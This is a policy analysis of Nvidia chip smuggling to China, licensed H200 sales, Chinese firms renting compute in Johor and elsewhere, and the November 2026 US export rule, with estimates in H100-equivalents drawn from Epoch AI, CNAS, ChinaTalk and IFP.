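In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert American servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw is a co-founder of Super Micro, Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was a contractor. Prosecutors allege that from about October 2023 they used a company in Southeast Asia to buy servers containing Nvidia chips and send them on to China. That company accounted for one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025,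 according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

Prosecutors value the company's purchases at about $2.5 billion. They specifically allege that $510 million in servers reached China in April and May 2025, though they also say the company diverted most of what it ordered. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in purchases went to China. At the average price in Epoch's database, the full amount would be about 141,000 H100e, and $510 million would be about 29,000.

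Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors say Sun also helped deceive a US inspector with dummy servers. The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not show how many servers reached China.

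Liaw pleaded not guilty and his trial was set for November 2, 2026, while Chang remained a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which denies knowing about the scheme and has cut ties with all three. Investigators reportedly traced servers through Thailand to Alibaba, but Alibaba denies receiving any banned Nvidia hardware.

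### Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg. When Nvidia cataloged the company's servers at several sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI uses the difference, 50,000 chips, as its figure for Megaspeed. Most of these are Blackwells. Some could have been in storage or at other sites, so Epoch's model uses a range from zero to 50,000 for the number that went to China.

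If Megaspeed sent no chips to China, and only the $510 million worth of Super Micro servers arrived, the total in Epoch's database would fall from 282,000 to about 59,000 H100-equivalents.

Nobody outside the company seems to know for certain who owns Megaspeed. It was once part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. Swiftdata, a Singaporean company, bought it in 2023, but C4ADS could not establish who owns Swiftdata. Internal documents show $13.3 billion in deals involving Nvidia chips, including deals with an Alibaba subsidiary and suppliers linked to the Chinese server maker Inspur, according to Äripäev's *Sisedokumendid paljastavad Nvidia kiipidega seotud 13 miljardi dollari äri* (2026). These deals could include rentals in Southeast Asia, so their value is a poor measure of how many chips went to China.

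US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed but has not charged it, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

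The case became widely known in November 2026, after reports of a personal relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The Shanghai data center with the GB300 rack is also linked to her. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent the chips there, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*.

On November 23, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. This is a lower standard than proof that they had already diverted chips. One of the seven is a Singaporean unit of Alibaba, which denies ever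 diverting restricted chips. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, asked why the listing had taken so long.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that listing Megaspeed will do much. BIS did not give the company a Footnote 4 designation, which would have extended US controls to more of the foreign-made goods it buys, and Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan. However, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Megaspeed therefore needs a license for those chips and can expect BIS to refuse it. The omission could still matter for less powerful chips.

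### Aivres

Aivres, a California server company, shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from legal trade. Its parent company, Inspur, has been on the US Entity List since March 2023, but Aivres itself is not on the list. Aivres changed its name from Inspur Systems soon after Inspur was listed.

Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology from the United States to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion in computers with Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment, according to trade records in The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*. Megaspeed was one of the buyers, and others also served Alibaba and ByteDance. If the machines stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies used them remotely, this was rental, not smuggling. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* points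 out that the records do not establish that restricted chips went to China illegally.

The New York Times described a second route that looks more like smuggling. Other Inspur subsidiaries supplied an electronics manufacturer in Malaysia, which shipped expensive, unlabeled servers to Maginfra, a new company in China that has sold high-performance computers to Chinese universities and state-owned companies. The trade records do not show which chips were in the servers.

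US law forbids anyone, anywhere, from buying restricted products on behalf of a company on the Entity List. US officials have started looking into Aivres, but the state of their inquiry is unclear. Inspur, Aivres and Maginfra did not respond to the newspaper. Nvidia replied that it does not support diverted products and that it sells to partners who work with it to follow the export rules.

Epoch AI does not list Aivres as a separate case. Aivres appears to have supplied some of Megaspeed's hardware, which Epoch already counts, so adding all of Aivres's exports to the total would count that hardware twice.

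### Other estimates

Epoch AI compared its medians with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk:

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 chips, 103,000 H100e | 169,000 chips, 159,000 H100e |
| 2025 | 216,000 chips, 312,000 H100e | 280,000 chips, 480,000 H100e |
| Both years | 378,000 chips, 452,000 H100e | 466,000 chips, 663,000 H100e |

The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the totals because the estimates come from simulations. Measured in H100e, Epoch's 2025 figure is about 54% higher than ChinaTalk's because it includes 30% more chips and about 19% more compute per chip. Epoch assumed that about half the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells. The Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting on the grey market both support this assumption.

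All three estimates have wide ranges. CNAS gave 20,000 to 800,000 chips for 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk gave 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e for the two years. The estimates are also only partly independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch's resale model uses many of CNAS's assumptions.

IFP's total for 2026 is about 350,000 H100e higher than Epoch's median for the end of 2025, a smaller increase than the 480,000 H100e Epoch estimates for 2025 alone. The two groups may have counted differently, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown. But a slowdown would make sense, because the United States had licensed more sales and investigators had broken up several large operations. Smuggling continued, however. In autumn 2026, US authorities arrested a technology executive in California in a case involving $300 million worth of Nvidia servers, and Taiwan indicted nine people in a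 case involving B300s.

### A check with Malaysian trade data

When Malaysia sells servers to China, both countries should record the sale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

Smuggling would produce this pattern if the exporter lied and the importer told the truth. An exporter in Malaysia has a reason to describe AI servers as something else, as the shipper did in the October 2026 seizure, but a Chinese importer has less reason to lie because buying the servers breaks no Chinese law.

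The gap can be converted roughly into chips. In Epoch's database, the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers equals 141,000 H100e, so at the same prices:

$3.2 billion ÷ $2.5 billion × 141,000 ≈ 180,000 H100e

If importers declared grey-market prices twice as high, the estimate would be about 90,000 H100e. Malaysia would account for roughly 14% to 27% of Epoch's median for all smuggling. That share is plausible for one of several routes, but the chips could be ones Epoch already counts in its cases, including those missing from Megaspeed.

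Two countries' trade records can differ without any smuggling. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't, but this normally adds only a few percent, and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Trade through a third place matters more. If a Malaysian factory sells a server through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that trade through Hong Kong used to raise American import figures above China's export figures in the same way. Malaysia may also leave goods that only pass through its free trade zones out of its export figures.

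Some of the $3.2 billion worth of servers may also have been legal, since Chinese companies could legally buy servers with H20s for much of this period and customs data does not show which chip is inside a server. Epoch describes the pattern only as "consistent with" smuggling. The data fits large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but can't establish how much there was.

Malaysia imported enough servers to supply a smuggling trade to China. In March 2025, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia, up from $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia's growing data centers bought many of them, and companies were also stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect.

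### Nvidia's position

Nvidia long denied that smuggling was a serious problem. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. He also said Nvidia had checked data centers around the world and found no diversion.

On December 3, 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips to China. He blamed complex supply chains that extend beyond Nvidia's direct customers. He said Nvidia had followed the law and had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them.

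Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness." Dan Traficonte, an expert on technology competition at Northeastern University, thinks Nvidia could have done everything possible and still missed a customer that hid its diversion well. The evidence fits either view. The front company in the Super Micro case bought from a server maker rather than Nvidia, but Megaspeed was Nvidia's own customer.

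Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies and their subsidiaries. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, perhaps temporarily, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. These restrictions should make it much harder for front companies there to get chips. Smugglers could still buy them elsewhere, including in the United States, where Hao Global got its chips.

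## What do licensed chip sales to China do to the gap?

Licensed sales had barely changed the compute gap by December 2026. US officials approved the export of about 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, which would provide roughly as much compute as Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. But the Chinese government seems to have let in only tens of thousands. About 600,000 more were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. If Chinese companies could use those, the US lead would fall from about five to one to a little over four to one.

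### Selling chips below the frontier

Since 2022 Nvidia has designed weaker chips for China to comply with US rules. Supporters of such sales want Chinese companies to buy American chips instead of Huawei's, but only chips worse than the ones American developers use, and it is hard to decide how much worse they should be.

Both governments changed their positions on the H20, the main chip of this kind. The Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025, which Feith considers the right decision, but let them resume in July, along with sales of AMD's similar MI308. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, objected that the H20 was far better than anything Chinese companies could make in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

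Then the Chinese government turned against these chips. It discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September 2025 it ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, as The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* reports. Customs officers began inspecting shipments at major ports. Nvidia's H20 sales came to only about $50 million in its third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*

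On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

### The January 2026 rule

The rule that Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials wrote to carry out this decision took effect on January 15, 2026. It covers chips that were already on sale in the United States, with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X is only just below the first. To get a case-by-case review instead of a likely refusal, the exporter has to meet these conditions:

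- **Volume:** The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- **US supply:** The exports cannot delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States has to test a sample from each shipment there. It confirms the chips' speed, memory and connections to other chips.
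- **Customers:** The buyer has to screen its own customers (KYC) and keep military and blacklisted users from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.
- **Models:** A buyer that rents out the chips cannot pass on the weights of models trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

The volume cap limits a chip's total shipments to China to half its total shipments to American customers, counted from when the chip first went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s to American customers, it could send 1 million to China, regardless of how many chips China was making itself. The cap stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips. Read literally, it also bars any chip sold only in China.

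The customer checks depend heavily on what the buyer discloses. BIS says it will routinely verify the exporter's statements, but the House Select Committee on the CCP points out that US officials need Chinese permission to inspect chipmaking machines in China, and visits can take months to arrange. Inspecting chips would probably be no easier.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Chinese-owned companies elsewhere still face a presumption of denial, so Alibaba could get a license for H200s more easily in Hangzhou than in Malaysia.

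Trump also said the government would take 25% of the sales. The BIS rule does not mention this charge. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips have to enter the United States for testing, and that the government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that Congress examine whether the government has the authority to take a share of licensed sales.

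### What the two governments approved and what arrived

Reports of how many H200s China received differ mainly because the situation kept changing:

- **December 2025:** Nvidia planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million.
- **January 2026:** Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country. Late in the month, the government approved purchases of more than 400,000 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, as The Business Times' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* reports.
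- **March 2026:** Two senior Democrats said they had reviewed the first US license for H200s, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026).
- **May 2026:** About ten companies had US permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.
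- **July 2026:** Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports.
- **August 2026:** ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*.
- **Early November 2026:** Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.
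- **November 17, 2026:** Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China.

Two days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing data. Chip companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent, Baidu and BYD got all the chips they had asked for, while Alibaba got 75,000 of about 950,000.

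Nvidia's licensed sales to China seem too small to account for the 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong stockpile, a figure that comes from two unnamed people. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. A server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 on the Chinese grey market a year earlier, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips. At half that price, closer to what Nvidia might charge, it would buy 128,000. Nvidia or its partners may therefore still have owned most of the stockpile, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

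Regulators had been directing buyers to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong. But the city's 47 data centers have a total capacity of about 581 megawatts, and 500,000 H200s would need about 625, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A large new data center cluster there is not due to open until 2029. The shortage on the mainland tripled the grey-market price of an H200 server in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000).

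The Chinese government wants its companies to rely less on American technology and to buy Chinese chips. It also reportedly worries that the H200s have hidden vulnerabilities, because they pass through the United States on the way to China. In July officials reportedly told large developers that they could buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in all for training, and should give Chinese chips priority for inference. This would reserve the scarce Nvidia chips for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest.

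Supply also limits sales of the weaker Nvidia graphics cards that US rules still allow. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards in 2026, but Nvidia told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they wanted, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Each card is equivalent to at most 0.3 H100e, so 10% of the order would add at most about 90,000 H100e.

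### How much 880,000 chips would matter

The approved chips come to around 950,000 H100e, counting at least 225,000 AMD chips at about 1.3 H100e each and the rest as H200s. That is more than Huawei's entire output for 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000 H100e. It is about 85% of what all Chinese designers together will probably produce in 2026, but only 4% of Nvidia's output.

Before the H200 decision, the Trump administration considered allowing sales of the B30A to China. The B30A is a Blackwell chip with one logic die instead of two. It would have offered half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 for about half the price, so a Chinese developer could have matched an American cluster by buying twice as many chips. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how these sales would change the US lead in newly acquired compute.

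IFP assumed that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents in 2026 and that China would make 167,000. US customers would get 75% of the American chips that did not go to China. These numbers produce its forecast of a 31-fold US lead with no sales and no smuggling:

(6.89 million × 0.75) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

In one scenario, Chinese companies buy 16% of the American chips, and the factories cannot make more to replace them:

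(6.89 million × 0.84 × 0.75) ÷ (6.89 million × 0.16 + 167,000) ≈ 3.4

American customers lose 16% of their supply, while China's supply rises more than sevenfold because it makes so few chips itself. In IFP's most extreme scenario, China also buys comparable chips from other American companies and acquires 1.1 times as much compute as the United States.

Trump did not approve the B30A, but the same method works for the H200. The table uses IFP's figures for new compute and starts with a five-to-one US lead in the total compute each country can use, including what China rents. A B300 counts as 3.4 H100e. The table also assumes that the H200s sold to China do not displace chips for American customers.

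| Licensed chips that Chinese companies can use | Approximate compute | US lead in new compute, 2026 | US lead in available compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| Five deliveries of 10,000 H200s | 50,000 H100e | 28 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| The reported Hong Kong stockpile | 600,000 H100e | 15 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Every chip BIS approved | 950,000 H100e | 12 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| Every chip requested | at least 3.4 million H100e | 4 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |

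H200s could matter more for frontier training than these ratios imply, because Huawei's chips lag most in training. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four companies split the chips equally and each put its share in one data center, each site would have almost three times the compute of the largest data center then operating.

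The demand in McGuire's scenario was realistic, since companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips. But BIS approved the sale of only a quarter of them, and most of those never reached the mainland.

In early 2026, the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300 equivalents that year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to make up about 60% of the total and Huawei's chips about 25%. That 60% is roughly 650,000 H200s, close to the number reported in Hong Kong. His forecast was about right on how many chips Nvidia would make available, but the Chinese government kept most of them out.

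### The case for selling

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 13% in 2024, even though Nvidia's sales there rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion. In autumn 2026, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips, about 2.2% of its data-center revenue. A 25% charge on all those licensed sales would have raised $600 million for the government. When factories cannot meet demand, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for another customer, so the sale adds little to Nvidia's total revenue.

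The supply conditions in the BIS rule may not prevent this competition for chips, because they cover American orders and factory capacity but do not mention HBM. All three major HBM suppliers had warned that it would be short in 2026, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Each H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, so the chips reportedly in Hong Kong would hold about 85 million gigabytes, enough for nearly 300,000 B300s.

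Trump mainly argued that selling H200s would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so keep American companies ahead. Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." If Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei has fewer customers to help it improve its own. IFP replied that Huawei could sell every chip it made anyway, because demand exceeded its production. It also expected the Chinese government to reserve part of the market for domestic chips. Later events have supported both points. The United States can't keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips if their own government won't let the chips in, though whether denying China chips speeds up its chipmaking is a separate question.

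However, IFP also predicted that the import restrictions would soon be lifted or narrowed. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. China was then offered much better chips and still refused most of them. The simpler explanation now seems to be that China really wants to be self-sufficient, though it might have been holding out for Blackwells.

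Bargaining is another reason to sell, since the H200 decision followed trade talks between the two countries. Some former US officials object to trading security decisions for concessions or revenue. The United States used to refuse when China sought such trades, according to the Congressional Research Service. Chip sales also give the United States little leverage when China doesn't want the chips.

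### The case against selling

The Trump administration argues that the chips it lets China buy are generations behind the latest technology, as Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports. Moolenaar thinks the administration should instead compare them with the best chips China can make in large numbers. By that standard the H200 was a large improvement, with twice the processing speed of Huawei's Ascend 950. McGuire expected that advantage to last until late 2027, but Huawei now plans to launch the 960DT, which should be at least as fast as the H200, in early 2027.

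Older chips can also be very useful in large numbers. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still mainly used Hopper chips, according to IFP figures that Asianet Newsable cites.

Critics also worry about who receives the chips. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. McGuire called this "astonishing." Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but the Pentagon did not formally relist Alibaba, Baidu and BYD until June 2026, after BIS had approved chip sales to them. A listed company does not automatically count as a military end user under the BIS rule. The Commerce Department says the rule added significant security requirements, and Nvidia says the licenses came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

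The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block individual exports of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the bill in January 2026, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026).

For now, the Chinese government has more control over how quickly these chips add to China's compute. Hindustan Times suggests that it could release the Hong Kong stockpile if the November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad worsen the shortage. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping would not prevent that, because the chips are already in Hong Kong.

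## How much does China gain by renting chips abroad?

Renting gives Chinese companies about 1.2 million H100e. By ChinaTalk's November 2026 estimates, that is roughly a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. Nearly all the rented capacity that researchers can locate is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 could cut off much of it. ChinaTalk estimates this would delay China by about six months, but the figure depends heavily on how many licenses BIS grants and how well it enforces the rule.

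### Why a company could rent what it could not buy

BIS long treated renting out compute as a service outside its rules, and the companies in Malaysia and elsewhere that did so usually didn't need a license to buy the chips either.

Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that BIS has much less power over American data centers than foreign ones, because selling a chip to a company in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. BIS could have restricted foreign data centers by attaching conditions to export licenses, but did not. Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries, because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

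Renting abroad may have been less clearly legal than most people assumed. An older rule requires a license for chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent. In November 2026 BIS said this had always included chips in a data center where such a company remotely used more than half the compute. Holland & Knight calls this an expansive clarification, and BIS has advised companies in violation to report themselves. Yet BIS (2026) guidance from May had told bona fide data-center operators who otherwise followed the rules that they did not need to stop. If BIS's newer reading holds, some of the largest rentals may have broken the rules from the start.

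### Johor and Batam

Singapore has excellent network connections but little room for data centers. Limits on new capacity slowed growth there, according to DC Byte's *Market Spotlight SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025), and developers built nearby in the Malaysian state of Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam. Johor had no data centers in 2020, according to Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*. One of its main sites, in the town of Kulai, used to be a textile complex.

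Chinese companies could rent chips in Johor, Malaysia, at a scale that few sites in China match. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that the largest Johor campus has the computing power of 584,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draws 473 megawatts and cost $17.9 billion. The campus has about seven times the compute of Huawei's Horinger campus and about 40% of that of Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI lists as the largest AI data center.

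Epoch doesn't know who owns the chips at Nusajaya, but the operator, DayOne, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is ByteDance. DayOne's two Johor campuses, Nusajaya and Kempas, and a site run by Bridge Data Centres together hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch has linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at Oracle's site in Batam.

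Chinese companies have also made smaller deals elsewhere. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI for finance and science, and Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations that have sought restricted technology through cloud services in other countries. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

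### How much they rent

Cloud companies do not publish their Chinese customers' usage, so researchers have to estimate limits on it from other data. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) started with the 20 million H100e of chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out compute, which left about 16 million, and then the chips that cloud companies had set aside for leading American AI developers, which left 11 million. Classifying the buyers that Epoch AI had not identified brought the total to about 9 million.

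That is an upper bound on what Chinese companies could rent. They must be renting far less, because the same chips serve every other cloud customer in the world. King's lower bound of 670,000 H100e is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million in April, and Johor has grown a lot since then.

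The lower bound is only about 7% of the compute available to rent, so a few large unreported contracts would raise it considerably. These contracts could be in the United States, where most of this compute is located and little is publicly known about Chinese customers.

Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they are newer than most chips in China and sit in larger clusters. Before the new rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the large Chinese internet companies to double their overseas leasing to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, according to ChinaTalk. That is about 7% of the data-center capacity the United States is expected to have by the end of 2026.

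### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

The weights of some Chinese models contain evidence of the chips their developers used. UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, examined models with published weights and matched six released since April 2026 to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). The six are two versions of DeepSeek V4, two versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and one model each from MiniMax and Ant Group.

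Before training starts, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers. The chip divides this job among its processor cores, so the number of cores affects which random number each weight receives. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 cores, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training then changes the weights but leaves traces of the starting values. The researchers recreated those values for different core counts and checked which version matched the published weights. The match disappeared when they used the wrong core count, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

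According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, the researchers also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. Specially configured AMD chips could in principle leave the same pattern. The researchers ruled this out for one of the DeepSeek models and consider it very unlikely for the other five.

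This is strong evidence that Blackwell chips generated the starting weights, but weaker evidence that they were used for the training that followed. A developer could have done that training on other chips, though moving a large training run to different hardware would be odd. The method cannot show where the chips were. No one has reported a US license for these companies to own Blackwells, so they must have rented or smuggled them, and US officials say DeepSeek's were smuggled. The finding shows how much leading Chinese developers depend on chips they can't legally buy, but not how many they rent.

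### The November 2026 rule

BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data center outside the United States that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of compute to Chinese companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips those companies can use there. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

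A B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so about 222 of them, or roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, reach the limit. That limit is low for training. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Even running without interruption at 40% of that speed, 758 H100s would need more than a year for a run of 10^25 operations, about the size of Meituan's LongCat-2.0. With 8-bit numbers, they would need about six months. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much compute without a license, according to WilmerHale.

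A company cannot avoid the limit just by splitting its work among several buildings. Data centers count as one if they pool their resources, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this includes sites linked digitally to balance workloads. A chatbot service spread across ten small sites could therefore still exceed the limit.

The rule covers any customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. It also covers indirect customers, so if a Singaporean company rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, the data center is providing compute "for" the Chinese company. Chip suppliers must obtain information about the data center's customers and who owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide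 enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the restricted use.

The rule covers chips already installed abroad because BIS treats a change of use as a new transfer. According to the National Law Review, a data center that bought its chips for European customers and later rents them to Alibaba needs a license for the switch. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS will consider applications case by case and has not said what criteria it will use.

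A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Around 40 countries already had such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on each shipment, including the chip model, quantity and end users. This exemption does not extend to renting, so Oracle can receive chips in Batam without a license under the country requirement, but its suppliers need one if they know it will rent more than 12 million TPP to Tencent.

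BIS also made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show someone. No license is needed if the Chinese customer uses the compute only for this purpose and the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

The law firm WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the existing statute supports every part of the rule, so a data-center operator that loses a major customer would have grounds to consider a lawsuit. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The House has passed versions of the bill, but it has not become law.

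### How long a delay?

ChinaTalk measured the effect in months of compute delay, or how much later China reaches a given amount of compute because of the rule. If China would have had 5 million H100 equivalents in March but instead reaches that amount in June, the delay is three months. The model counts installed compute, including rentals, in clusters of more than 2,000 chips.

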